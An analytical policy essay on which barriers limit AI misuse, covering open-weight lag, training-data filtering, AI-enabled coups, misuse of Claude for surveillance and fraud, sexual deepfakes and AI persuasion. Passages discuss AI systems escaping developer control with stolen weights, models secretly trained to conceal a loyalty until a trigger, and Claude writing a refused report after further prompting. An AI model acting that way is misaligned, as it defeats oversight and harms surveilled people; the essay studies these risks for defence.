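How long others must wait for a capability depends on their quickest route to it. Someone with $100,000 might wait about three years before they could train a model equal to one that costs $100 million to train today. But if another developer publishes the weights of an equally good model after four months, people who can rent chips to run it wait only four months. The wait may be longer for people who need the model to run on a home computer, or for uses that require thousands of expensive attempts.

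Computer security provides a recent example. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it withheld the model from the general public because of its hacking ability and warned that others would soon have similar models. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, identifies Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the open-weight model that reached the same level. Its weights had been public for more than a month when he first wrote about it, a few weeks before the end of October. The gap between the two models was therefore about five months, close to the lag of six to seven months that Epoch AI found for computer security.

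Outsiders can prepare only once they know a capability exists. If a company keeps a model secret for three months and an open-weight equivalent appears five months after the announcement, the capability has been in few hands for eight months, but most defenders have had only five to prepare. Earlier disclosure gives defenders more of that period to prepare without slowing anyone's research.

Estimates of the buffer are also averages, and a single company could end it by publishing its best model the day training finishes. Developers could lengthen the buffer by preventing distillation or delaying open releases, but only if nearly all of them did so, just as screening DNA orders works poorly when some suppliers opt out.

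### Leaving hazardous material out of training

A developer who plans to publish a model's weights cannot rely on filters or account bans after release, but can choose what data to train the model on. Ordinary text is abundant, and Reflection AI trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens of text and other data. Hazardous material is a tiny part of such a collection, so the developer can leave it out without running short of data.

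Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026) reported that removing material about cyberattacks reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement. Much of the skill needed to attack software is the ability to understand and write it, and Moonshot could not remove that without ruining a model it sells to programmers.

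Leaving material out of the training data may work better where a harmful task depends on specialised facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 paper, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained several small language models from scratch after filtering out text related to biological threats. The models knew less about that subject, with no measured loss of other abilities. They also resisted further training on it more than ten times as well as models given safeguards after training. However, they could still use hazardous information supplied with a question.

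These models had 6.9 billion parameters, while Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion. A much larger model may be able to work out some of what was filtered out of its training data, because Anthropic found that general reasoning carries over from one subject to another. The experiment is good evidence that filtering can make a small open-weight model safer, but weaker evidence that it can do the same for a frontier model.

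Some biological AI models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from its training data. Each developer currently makes such choices for itself. *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, a 2026 policy article in *Science*, proposes a common system that would restrict access to the small share of new data most likely to give AI models dangerous abilities, while leaving most biological data open.

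When a developer leaves material out of a model's training data, how long the omission lasts depends mainly on whether the material is available elsewhere. If it is on the public internet, the next developer can include it, and an AI agent with a search tool may find it without any training. Unpublished data is harder to replace because someone would have to repeat the laboratory work that produced it. Restricting access to such data is a mixed barrier, because the rule works only while the experiments are slow and expensive to repeat. The barrier will weaken if automated laboratories make the experiments cheaper, and it cannot take back data that researchers have already shared.

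### AI systems acting by themselves

An AI system that acted against its developer's intent, without a human attacker, would still depend on physical resources. To operate independently, it would need a copy of its weights outside the developer's control, chips to run them on, and either money to pay for the chips or stolen access to them.

These requirements are modest compared with the cost of training. If the system were the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the 18 chips from the earlier estimate would cost about $240,000 to $470,000 a year. That would stop a system with no income, but a small company spends as much on a few employees, and criminals already run AI agents on stolen access. The chips would also be hard to notice. According to Epoch AI, the largest known AI data centre has the capacity of 1.5 million comparable chips, about 80,000 times as many.

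Barnett lists the release of autonomous AI models among the developments that governments would find almost impossible to reverse. Containing such a model would mean watching every small group of chips that could run it, which he considers much harder than watching the large clusters used for training. A government also could not easily prove to others that it had deleted every copy.

An AI system running in its developer's own data centre has less need for money or stolen weights. The company has already paid for the chips and electricity, and it may have given the system broad access so that it can do useful work. If the system misbehaves, the limits on it are the developer's monitoring and access restrictions, which are rules. Scarce resources therefore offer the least protection in the few places where the most capable models run.

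Resources are a more serious obstacle to a system that tries to build a stronger successor. A final training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars and needs thousands of chips working together, which would be difficult to obtain in secret. Barnett mainly worries that an AI able to do AI research could discover more efficient methods without a large training run, which would raise *r* for everyone. But Epoch AI argues that if the biggest gains from new methods appear only at a large scale, even a brilliant researcher with few chips would struggle to make fast progress. The experiments behind that argument were small, and Epoch AI considers the matter unsettled.

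The cost of training also limits how many organisations can create a system of this kind. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, and a handful of factories make nearly all the advanced chips. Governments can apply rules at these sites, just as they can control banknote paper to limit counterfeiting. Barnett discusses an international agreement that would ban training above a set amount of computing power and require inspectors to monitor large clusters.

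Such a rule would weaken as training became more efficient. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that if efficiency improves threefold each year, a model that needed 10,000 chips in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024. By the same formula as before, a single chip could match a model that takes 100,000 today in about ten and a half years at that rate, or in five years if efficiency improved tenfold each year. Inspectors would lose track of training long before then, because they would have to watch ever smaller clusters. Barnett therefore thinks an agreement lasting more than a few months would probably also have to restrict some research into more efficient training.

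## Does AI remove the need for other people's cooperation?

A government can usually obtain the materials, skills and computing power that a lone attacker lacks. But it still needs people to read intercepted messages, guard prisoners and fire on crowds, and any of them may refuse, leak or change sides. Repression, mass surveillance, war and seizures of power have all depended on their cooperation.

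The need for people is a built-in barrier under the sorting test, because somebody has to do the work even if everyone ignores the law. People's reasons for refusing, such as conscience, professional duty or fear of prosecution, are rules, so the combined barrier is mixed. A law against illegal orders works because the people needed to carry them out can refuse. If machines do the work instead, the law may remain in force but leave nobody in a position to refuse.

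### The Stasi

By 1988, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, relied on 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 informers, according to the BStU, the German authority that kept its files. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) gives the country's population as 16 million, so the Stasi had one employee or informer for about every 57 inhabitants.

The Stasi could use its most laborious methods on only relatively few people. One of these methods was "decomposition", a hidden campaign to destroy someone psychologically. Spiekermann (2014), in *The Stasi at Home and Abroad*, cites an estimate that it directly affected 1,000 to 10,000 people. Some historians attribute this low number to the agency's limited resources.

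The need for cooperation did not prevent repression, since enough people cooperated for about four decades, but it mattered more at the end. In the 1980s many Stasi employees became alienated from the party leadership and resigned to failure, and when the opposition demanded change, the agency "simply surrendered", as Spiekermann puts it. Citizens first occupied a Stasi office on December 4, 1989, and stormed the Berlin headquarters six weeks later.

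AI replacements for the Stasi's employees would not have become demoralized, and they might have cost less than a security service whose constant growth was draining the state's resources. But they would not have changed the fact that East Germans could get news from Western media, or that the party itself was neither willing nor able to crush the opposition by force.

### The argument that AI removes the check

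Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. The main argument has five steps:

1. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to help.
2. AI will become able to do these people's jobs, including physical work.
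3. Competition between armies and between companies will push institutions to adopt it.
4. Some AI systems will put one leader's orders first, either openly or because someone has secretly trained them to.
5. That leader can then take power, and keep it, without needing many supporters.

The remaining protection would be law and the design of institutions, such as rules about who can give orders to military AI. Forethought published the paper in April 2025 and stresses that the argument concerns AI far more capable than the systems of that time.

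History suggests that leaders need other people's cooperation, although refusal often only delays them. In 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy refused and left office, and the next official in line carried out the order. The outcry contributed to Nixon's resignation less than ten months later. Soldiers have often refused to join coups, but Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, so their leaders must have found enough willing people.

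A plan that needs fewer people is also easier to keep secret. If each of *n* participants independently has a probability *p* of exposing the plan, the chance that at least one does so is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 1%, the chance is about 63% with 100 participants, 10% with ten and 1% with one. Real participants influence each other, so these figures are only illustrative.

The need for other people's cooperation could stop restraining leaders long before AI can do every job. Suppose a security service has 100,000 employees, 30,000 of whom would carry out an illegal order. A leader who needs 80,000 people to carry it out will fail. If AI reduces the number needed to 20,000, the leader can succeed by choosing only from the willing, provided he can tell who they are.

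### What surveillance costs

The second step, AI becoming able to do these people's jobs, is most advanced in surveillance. Technology had made it cheap to collect information about people before today's AI models existed. In their 2014 article *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, Bankston and Soltani compared the costs of different ways for US police to track someone. Gizmodo's *It's Insanely Cheap for Cops to Track Your Cell Phone* reports that secretly following a car cost up to $275 an hour, while tracking a phone cost as little as $0.04.

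At those rates, 28 days of continuous tracking, the period at issue in *Jones*, would cost $184,800 by car and about $27 by phone. This compares the highest price for one method with the lowest for the other, and both prices are more than a decade old. A satellite tracker was 28 times cheaper than having officers follow a suspect, according to IAPP's *Tracking Equipment Keeps Getting Cheaper, Study Finds*. Soltani concluded that low costs had "essentially eliminated" the protection that expense once gave people against large-scale surveillance.

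Someone still had to make sense of what the police collected, and AI can now do much of that work. Suppose 16 million people each write or say 3,000 words a day over the phone or internet, or about 4,000 tokens, and an AI model can read a million tokens for $1. Reading everything would cost $64,000 a day, or about $23 million a year. Paying 91,015 employees $30,000 a year each would cost about $2.7 billion a year.

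The Stasi's staff did much more than read, so the two sums cover different work. AI also makes mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one person in 1,000 each day, the police would have 16,000 false leads to check daily. Cheap analysis can therefore increase the demand for officers, unless the government is willing to act on the AI's judgement alone.

### Who used Claude for surveillance

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes surveillance operations that the company disrupted between January and July. The table covers five of them.

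| Who ran it | What Claude did | What still came from people or the state |
|---|---|---|
| A consultant working for Mali's state intelligence service | Most of the engineering for a national phone surveillance system | Access to phone networks, and agents to use the results |
| A Chinese intelligence office covering religious affairs | Translated sources and wrote files on religious leaders | The choice of targets, and any pressure on them |
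| Chinese local police and state security | Wrote daily reports and named ten private citizens for "control" | Officers to summon, question or follow people |
| Possibly a contractor for Chinese state security | Wrote and translated messages to recruit informers among Uyghurs in Syria | Money, and handlers for any recruits |
| Two units linked to Iranian security agencies | Built software and analysed 155,216 social media posts | A central records system, and staff to use the tools |

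The Malian case is the clearest example of AI replacing a team. One subscriber, probably based in Bamako, used Claude as his main engineering workforce. The system he built monitors about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks and can produce a file on any phone number.

Malian law requires a court order before phone companies disclose certain records. Anthropic found that the consultant had designed the system to get around this requirement. As long as the intelligence service had to ask a company for the records, an employee there could enforce the law by insisting on seeing the order, but a system that collects the data itself doesn't need that employee's cooperation.

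In the religious affairs case, a single office using AI produced thousands of investigations a month, work that Anthropic says once occupied many teams of analysts. The targets included Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhist groups and followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. The person running the operation in Syria did not know Arabic, so Claude took the place of an Arabic speaker, writing in the local dialect and translating replies during live conversations.

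However, AI had not made large organisations unnecessary. One of the Iranian units belonged to an organisation that had seven departments and offices across the provinces, and claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, said AI was making state surveillance cheaper without changing whom governments target, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

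Nearly all the operators in these cases worked for or alongside a state. They already had legal authority, access to records or police who could act on the results. A private group using the same AI would have lacked all three. The cases are good evidence that AI can replace engineers, translators and analysts, but they are no evidence that it can replace the people who arrest and imprison someone. Like Anthropic's other cases, they are a selected sample.

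### Can AI refuse like an official?

If AI takes over an official's work, it could in principle be trained to refuse orders, as the official could, and so still act as a check. Forethought does not expect AI to obey leaders slavishly by default, because developers, lawmakers and the public will press for systems that follow the law.

Claude's record in the surveillance cases is uneven. It refused the Iranian units' explicit requests for profiling and propaganda but helped with much of their surveillance software. It declined to help the operation in Syria with covert interrogation but wrote the operation's recruitment messages. In one of the Chinese police cases, it first refused to write a report on people the authorities considered troublesome, but wrote it after further prompting. Another Chinese office used Claude over many sessions without any intervention.

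Human officials also give in to pressure, but an official who refuses may resign publicly or talk to a journalist. The developer of a commercial AI model can provide part of the same check. The Malian consultant didn't need a team of engineers, who might have leaked the project, but his requests went to a foreign company, which noticed them, banned him and published an account of the case.

That did not stop the surveillance, because the finished system runs on AI models inside Mali that Anthropic cannot see or control. A state with a capable open-weight model can do all its work this way, leaving no human colleague or outside company to object. Forethought recommends configuring AI systems to alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup, but whoever controls a system's weights could train it not to alert anyone.

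Secret loyalty is a more speculative danger. An AI system might appear to serve an army while working for the executive whose company built it. Researchers have trained models to conceal a goal until a particular signal appears, but in 2025 Forethought described such deception as basic and easy to discover. It thought hiding a sophisticated loyalty in a prominent model would be very difficult because the work would involve too many people. But if AI did most of a company's research, fewer employees would be able to notice.

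A reader responding to *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong forum post about the paper, pointed out that anyone who takes power this way must trust the AI, which could then seize power for itself. That risk might deter a cautious plotter, but it would not protect everyone else, because an overconfident plotter might go ahead and lose control of the AI.

### Soldiers, police and drones

Machines are much further from replacing soldiers and police than from replacing analysts. A humanoid robot cost about $18 an hour to run in 2025, according to an estimate that Forethought cites, and large-scale production might cut this to less than $1. But the price matters only once robots can do the work, and Forethought acknowledges that they need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task.

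Armed drones are the main exception. In the war in Ukraine, a small attack drone that a pilot steers by video has typically cost about $500. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, reported in 2025 that 60% to 80% of these Ukrainian drones failed to reach their targets. At those rates, the hardware costs $1,250 to $2,500 for each drone that reaches its target, which even a poor state can afford.

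These drones normally need a trained pilot each, so an army's supply of pilots limits how many it can use at once. Software that flies the drones and chooses their targets would remove that limit, along with the pilot's chance to refuse. The small Russian team in Anthropic's weapons cases was trying to build such software for a drone swarm designed to select targets, including people, and detonate without a person's approval. The software had only reached testing, so the case is evidence that some developers want such a weapon, but not that they have a working one.

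A drone swarm would still need people to build, transport, charge and repair it. Drones can watch or kill a crowd, but they can't search homes, run a prison or keep a power station working, so a government that relied on them would still need human cooperation for most of its work.

A coup requires less than that. Forethought notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the plotters could keep the rest of the army from intervening. A modest number of obedient machines might also be enough if other forces hesitated. A coup therefore depends mainly on whether one person can command enough automated force at the decisive moment, which could happen well before an army has replaced most of its soldiers.

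### Institutions and rivals

Many people and organisations would oppose an attempt to take power with AI, and they would have AI too. Courts can declare orders unlawful, legislatures can withhold money, and other parts of the army or foreign governments may resist. A coup leader's AI would also run in data centres that need electricity and maintenance, and opponents could attack them or cut them off.

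This objection is convincing as long as several groups have AI of similar quality. Open-weight models trail the best public ones by only months, so people outside the leading companies can soon get capable AI too, although the companies' private models may be further ahead. Forethought agrees that the danger would be much greater if one project had a large lead. It worries that automating AI research could create such a lead, or that a government could merge the leading projects in the name of national security.

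Rivals offer less protection against a leader who already holds office and removes checks gradually. Such a leader does not need a secret army, because governments often have legal powers that they lack the staff to use fully. Cheap AI labour would let them investigate many more people or enforce minor laws selectively against opponents. AI could also replace employees in bodies that are supposed to limit the leader, such as an electoral commission.

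Current evidence supports this slower route much better than a sudden takeover by machines. AI already does part of the office work of repression, while a coup carried out mainly by robots remains hypothetical. The effect of automating this work depends on the country. Independent courts and journalists can expose selective enforcement, but in countries without them, officials' reluctance may have been one of the few remaining limits on repression.

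### Rules for autonomous weapons

No treaty yet specifically covers weapons that choose and attack targets with little or no human oversight. On November 21, 2026, governments meeting at the United Nations in Geneva pledged to develop new rules within two years but left open whether these would be legally binding. According to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), about 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. A diplomat from a country that favours new laws called the outcome disappointing but said it could have been much worse.

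ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) emphasised the lack of a firm commitment. Covering the same decision, Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) reported that Russia had blocked formal treaty negotiations and that the 128 countries involved would keep talking until 2028. The governments have agreed to work on rules, but until they finish, most limits will have to come from national law and each army's own policies. A treaty that the main arms producers did not join would not cover many of the most advanced weapons.

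International rules for war may not cover a government that turns such weapons on its own citizens. Forethought proposes several domestic rules to prevent this:

- Military AI must obey the law and refuse illegal orders.
- No single person may command enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup. Separate officers could control small groups of weapons, or large operations could require several people's approval.
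- Armies must buy AI from several independent developers, so that one company's hidden loyalty cannot affect every weapon.
- Autonomous weapons must have an off switch that people control and that works without the AI's cooperation.

One tentative proposal goes further and would forbid autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens, so a government would have to rely on human soldiers to respond to an uprising. This would deliberately preserve the need for other people's cooperation where it matters most.

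Under these rules, an army that waits for several approvals may react too slowly against an enemy that does not. A determined leader could also try to repeal them. Forethought replies that a leader would find some of them hard to remove alone, because suppliers, legislators or rival officials would lose power and could resist. This holds only if the rules are in place while those people can still stop a leader who ignores them, which means before the army relies on machines that obey him.

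## Which harms are limited by law and norms alone?

Someone who wants to humiliate a classmate with a fake nude picture needs only a photograph, an app and a few minutes. They need no help from anyone, whereas even a police state needs officers to make its arrests. Only laws, company policies and conscience, which also counts as a rule, can stop them. The same is true, or nearly true, of AI-made child sexual abuse imagery, fraud that imitates a trusted voice or face, and mass-produced political propaganda.

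| Harm | What someone needs | What remains scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of real people without consent | A photograph and an image tool | Nothing |
| AI-made child abuse imagery | An image tool and an ordinary computer | Nothing |
| Impersonation fraud | A recording of the person to imitate, and a way to reach the victim | The victim's trust, and somewhere to receive the money |
| Mass political persuasion | A language model and online accounts | The audience's attention and trust |

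An abusive image can do damage as soon as someone shares it, but a fraudster or propagandist still has to get a response from another person, who may be suspicious or busy.

### Sexual images of real people

Faking a convincing nude picture once took photo-editing skill and perhaps an hour of work. "Nudify" apps removed that small barrier for people who sought them out. At the end of December 2025, the barrier disappeared for users of the social network X, who found that its chatbot, Grok, would undress people in photographs and post the results publicly.

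The nonprofit AI Forensics analysed 50,000 posts mentioning Grok, starting on December 25, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later estimated from a sample of Grok's images that it had made about 3 million sexualised ones in 11 days, or roughly 190 a minute. A photo editor who spent an hour on each image and worked 2,000 hours a year would need 1,500 years to make that many. The estimate includes pictures of people in swimwear, and the researchers could not check who had consented, so it is not a count of illegal images.

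X first limited Grok's image generation to paying users. The UK prime minister's office objected that this merely made unlawful images a "premium service", and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok (Claims Journal, *Musk’s X Probed by UK Over Grok’s Thousands of Sexualized Images*, 2026). On January 12, the UK's online safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened a formal investigation. Three days later, X said it had taken measures to stop the Grok account from making intimate images of people. On January 26, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok to its service (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

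The UK government says its criticism got the function removed, but the blocks, the investigation and the bad publicity all came within about two weeks, so nobody can tell which mattered most. The change was incomplete. When Reuters reporters tested the Grok chatbot in mid-January with photographs of themselves and colleagues, it produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests. About two weeks later, it did so for 29 of 43.

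Formal enforcement has taken much longer. Ofcom was still publishing updates on its investigation in October 2026, nine months after opening it. In February, Ofcom explained that the UK's Online Safety Act does not fully cover AI chatbots. The Act deals mainly with material that users share with each other, so it may not apply to an image that someone makes in a private chat. Ministers responded with plans to bring chatbots under the law.

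Other laws now cover most of the path from making an image to sharing it:

| Place | Making or sharing an image | Removing it | Tools that make such images |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Publishing one has been a federal crime since May 2025; almost every state has its own deepfake law | Within 48 hours of a valid request, since May 2026 | No explicit federal offence for child abuse image-generators as of March 2026 |
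| United Kingdom | Creating one has been an offence since February 2026 | Within 48 hours of a report, under an April 2026 Act | The same Act creates offences for nudification tools and child abuse image-generators |
| European Union | Member states must make sharing one a crime by June 2027 | Platforms must act on reports, with no fixed number of hours | Ban on AI systems that make them, from December 2, 2026 |

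The US crime and the 48-hour deadline come from the Take It Down Act. IAPP's *Take It Down Act* notes that the criminal part covers both real and synthetic images and took effect when the president signed the law, while platforms had another year to prepare. Since May 19, 2026, websites and apps that host users' content have had to give people a way to request removal, and to delete the image, and any identical copies they know of, within 48 hours. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026), which protects US consumers, enforces these duties.

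The penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). If the FTC treated each ignored request as one violation, a platform that ignored 1,000 valid requests could owe about $53 million. The agency runs a website where people can report platforms that fail to act. The FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) suggests that platforms give every request a tracking number.

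The removal duty begins only after someone finds and reports the image. A new picture made from the same photograph isn't a copy, so the victim has to make another request. When a replacement costs nothing to make, removal can fall behind even if every platform meets the deadline. Hanna Basha, a British lawyer who represents victims, asked why the UK chose 48 hours instead of 24 or 12, and said many victims can't find where to report an image, according to IBTimes UK's *New UK Law Requires Tech Platforms to Remove Revenge Porn*.

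The UK and the EU have therefore also acted against the tools. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act* factsheet lists a new offence of making, adapting or supplying a nudification tool. The law firm Osborne Clarke notes that the offence applies to companies as well as individuals, and people can be personally liable for breaching the removal duty. In September, Ofcom separately warned platforms that they had weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of intimate images.

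The EU's ban is broader because it can apply to general-purpose AI. Companies may not sell systems that make this material unless the systems have adequate safeguards, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that, for developers, the ban applies where such images are the system's purpose or a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result. The ban should therefore cover a chatbot that makes people in photos appear undressed on request, but it might not cover an image editor that someone manages to misuse once.

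In Anderljung and Hazell's terms, a ban on dedicated tools has a high Targetedness Ratio, because an app built to make nude images of people without their consent has almost no legitimate users. Safeguards on general image tools are harder to target. A filter that blocks all nudity, for example, would also block medical illustrations and many historical artworks.

### Child abuse imagery

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a UK charity legally permitted to examine reported material, regularly publishes counts of AI-made child abuse imagery. Its *Harm without limits* (2026) describes how production has moved from technical specialists to ordinary users. Much of the software runs offline on home computers, so, as with open-weight models, nobody can withdraw it once people have it.

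This imagery harms real children. Some of it shows known victims of past abuse, and some is based on ordinary pictures of children. Sometimes IWF analysts can tell that an image is synthetic only because they recognise the child and know the event never happened.

The growth shown in the IWF's figures depends heavily on what is counted. The 2024 figures marked "about" below are the IWF's published totals for 2024 and 2025 combined, minus its published totals for 2025.

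| | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports with realistic AI imagery | 193 | 491 | Not given |
| AI images and videos | About 7,000 | 8,029 | Not given |
| AI videos only | 13 | 3,443 | Not given |
| AI images only | About 7,000 | About 4,500 | 6,310 |

Between 2024 and 2025, reports rose by 154%, but the number of images and videos rose by about 15%. Videos increased more than 260-fold, while still images fell by about a third. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) compares the first half of 2026 with all of 2025, which was a low year for still images. The half-year figure is slightly below the total for 2024, but if the second half of 2026 matched the first, the 2026 total would be about 80% higher than the 2024 total.

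The growth in video is almost certainly real. Better reporting could hardly explain a rise from 13 videos to 3,443 when the total number of confirmed reports rose by only 7%, and AI video tools improved greatly over the same period. The trend in still images is much less clear, because a single report can contain hundreds of them. Analysts will also miss some AI images that look like photographs, and they will miss more as the tools improve.

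AI-generated material is still a small part of confirmed child sexual abuse material. It appeared in 491 of the 312,030 reports that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) confirmed in 2025, or about one in 635. The total of 312,030 comes from The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026). The share is higher for video, at 5.4% (3,443 of 63,682 criminal videos). The IWF put 65% of these AI videos in its most extreme category, compared with 43% of the other videos.

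Children's own reports also suggest that the problem is growing. In the first half of 2026, under-18s in the UK made 420 reports of sexual images of themselves that they believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Not all of these images involved AI, and some of the increase may come from more children knowing about the reporting service.

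Sharing this material is illegal in most countries, but laws differ on AI-generated versions. UK law bans it regardless of how realistic it is or how it was made, and the Crime and Policing Act 2026 adds an offence for tools designed to produce it. According to the UK government's factsheet on the Act, ministers can authorise organisations to possess such tools for testing. Without that exception, someone checking what a tool could produce might be committing a crime.

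US prosecutors can charge people who produce AI-generated sexual imagery of children if it shows a real child or is legally obscene. But a federal district court has ruled that the Constitution may protect private possession of AI-made material. EU institutions were still negotiating a directive that would criminalise the tools for making such imagery when the Internet Watch Foundation published its report in March. The foundation has since urged them to act.

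### Impersonation fraud

A few seconds or minutes of someone's recorded speech is now enough to imitate their voice. In a 2025 experiment by Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid, listeners thought a cloned voice and the real one belonged to the same person about 80% of the time. They identified a cloned voice as artificial only about 60% of the time, not much better than guessing.

The best-known theft of this kind took place in Hong Kong in early 2024. An employee of the engineering company Arup joined a video call with what seemed to be the finance director and several colleagues, but all of them were fake. The employee then made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, totaling HK$200 million (about $25 million).

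Official statistics rarely show how much fraud depends on AI. The FTC recorded $12.5 billion in reported losses from all kinds of fraud in 2024, 25% more than in 2023. The number of reports hardly changed, at about 2.6 million, so more reporting can't explain the increase. But the share of people reporting fraud who said they had lost money rose from 27% to 38%. Fraudsters may have become more convincing, with or without AI, or people who lost nothing may have stopped reporting.

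A case described by Anthropic shows that AI can automate much of a fraud, though some of the work still needs people. A Chinese company ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human, and users paid to keep talking. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 invented characters run by Claude talked with at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages, an average of at most about 94 per person.

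AI had made conversation almost free, but users were suspicious, so the company still had to pay real people to make its apps seem genuine. It hired about one person for every three AI characters to make live video calls and follow users on social media. The company may not need these people for long, because the Arup thieves had already faked a group video call two years earlier.

Claude's safeguards did little to protect the users. The instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-playing service, and no single conversation revealed the deception. Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled, including some in which users disclosed serious illness or distress. Anthropic eventually banned the accounts and gave Apple and Google information about the apps, but it does not report how much money users lost.

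Moving the money may be the remaining barrier to fraud. A fraudster needs an account that can receive a payment, and must withdraw the money before a bank freezes it. Banks have to check who opens accounts, so this is a mixed barrier, like the screening of DNA orders. But most victims authorise the payment themselves, which makes it look normal. The FTC found that people lost more through bank transfers and cryptocurrency in 2024 than through all other payment methods combined.

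Suppose 10,000 fraudulent calls persuade ten people to pay and banks stop half of the payments, leaving five thefts. If AI allows ten times as many calls with the same success rate, banks would have to stop 95% of payments to keep thefts at five. But if the fraudsters have only enough bank accounts to receive five payments, the extra calls gain them nothing. The effect of AI depends on whether fraudsters run out of victims or accounts first. The rise in reported losses suggests that accounts are not scarce enough to stop fraud from growing.

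Fraud is illegal whatever tools people use, so most new rules try to strengthen the legal barrier. Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse most people who are tricked into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally, so the receiving bank loses money if it lets a fraudster keep an account.

UK Finance, the banks' trade association, recorded 8% fewer cases of this kind of fraud in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier, but total losses rose by 12%. The rule may have prevented some smaller frauds, or fraudsters may have shifted to fewer, larger ones. Comparing two half-years isn't enough to tell which happened, and the figures cover fraud with and without AI.

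### Mass-produced political persuasion

The largest experiments show that conversations with AI can change political opinions. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 people in the UK talk with 19 AI models about 707 political issues. The most persuasive setup moved people's views by an average of 15.9 points on a 100-point scale. Extra training for persuasion increased the effect by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual made little difference. The methods that made AI more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate.

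In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues studied real elections and found that a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That is roughly four times the effect of typical campaign advertisements in earlier elections. A chatbot supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points.

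These are large effects for political persuasion, but the participants had agreed to take part and nobody was arguing the other side. A change on an attitude scale is also not the same as a changed vote. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, a little over a third of the effect remained after a month.

Outside an experiment, a propagandist first has to get people to pay attention. If one in 1,000 people who received an unwanted message had a long conversation with the chatbot, and 3% of those changed their vote, a million messages would gain 30 votes. A better chatbot might double that, but getting one person in 100 to talk would multiply it by ten.

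*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 10,417 people in which chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements once people had seen them. Including the cost of reaching people, the researchers estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary campaign methods. AI has made writing almost free, but on this estimate it cuts the cost of persuasion by only a quarter to a half, because campaigns still have to reach people. The researchers also found that ordinary campaign methods were much easier to expand.

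The influence operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report support the same conclusion. Anthropic rated eight of them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one (a single community on one platform) to six. One reached category four, three reached category three, and four were lower. The table shows six of the eight.

| Operation | What it produced | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-run operation in the Central African Republic | Daily content for an established radio station | 4 |
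| One person in Bangladesh | At least 1,500 false headlines and 300 false stories | 3 |
| Operation linked to officials in the United Arab Emirates | About 300 fake accounts, and speeches for a United Nations meeting | 3 |
| French advertising firm | At least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites | 2 |
| Turkish technology company targeting Malaysia | About 1,000 fake accounts | 2 |
| One person in Kenya | Political posts in batches of 50 | 1 |

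Most of this material attracted little or no genuine interest. The French firm produced far more articles than most newsrooms could, in about 20 languages, but Anthropic found no sign that they spread beyond the firm's own network. The operation in the Central African Republic did better because it used a radio station that already had listeners. Anthropic also found four people using Claude to prepare material for Russian state media, and some of that material went on air.

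Other operators exploited people's trust in someone they already knew. A group aligned with an Iranian opposition movement had Claude study about 8,400 of an activist's posts and imitate him, then used the imitation to talk with his contacts inside Iran. Anthropic believes the contacts did not know they were talking to an imitation. This use of AI is more worrying than producing another thousand unread articles because it combines the persuasive power of conversation with an existing relationship.

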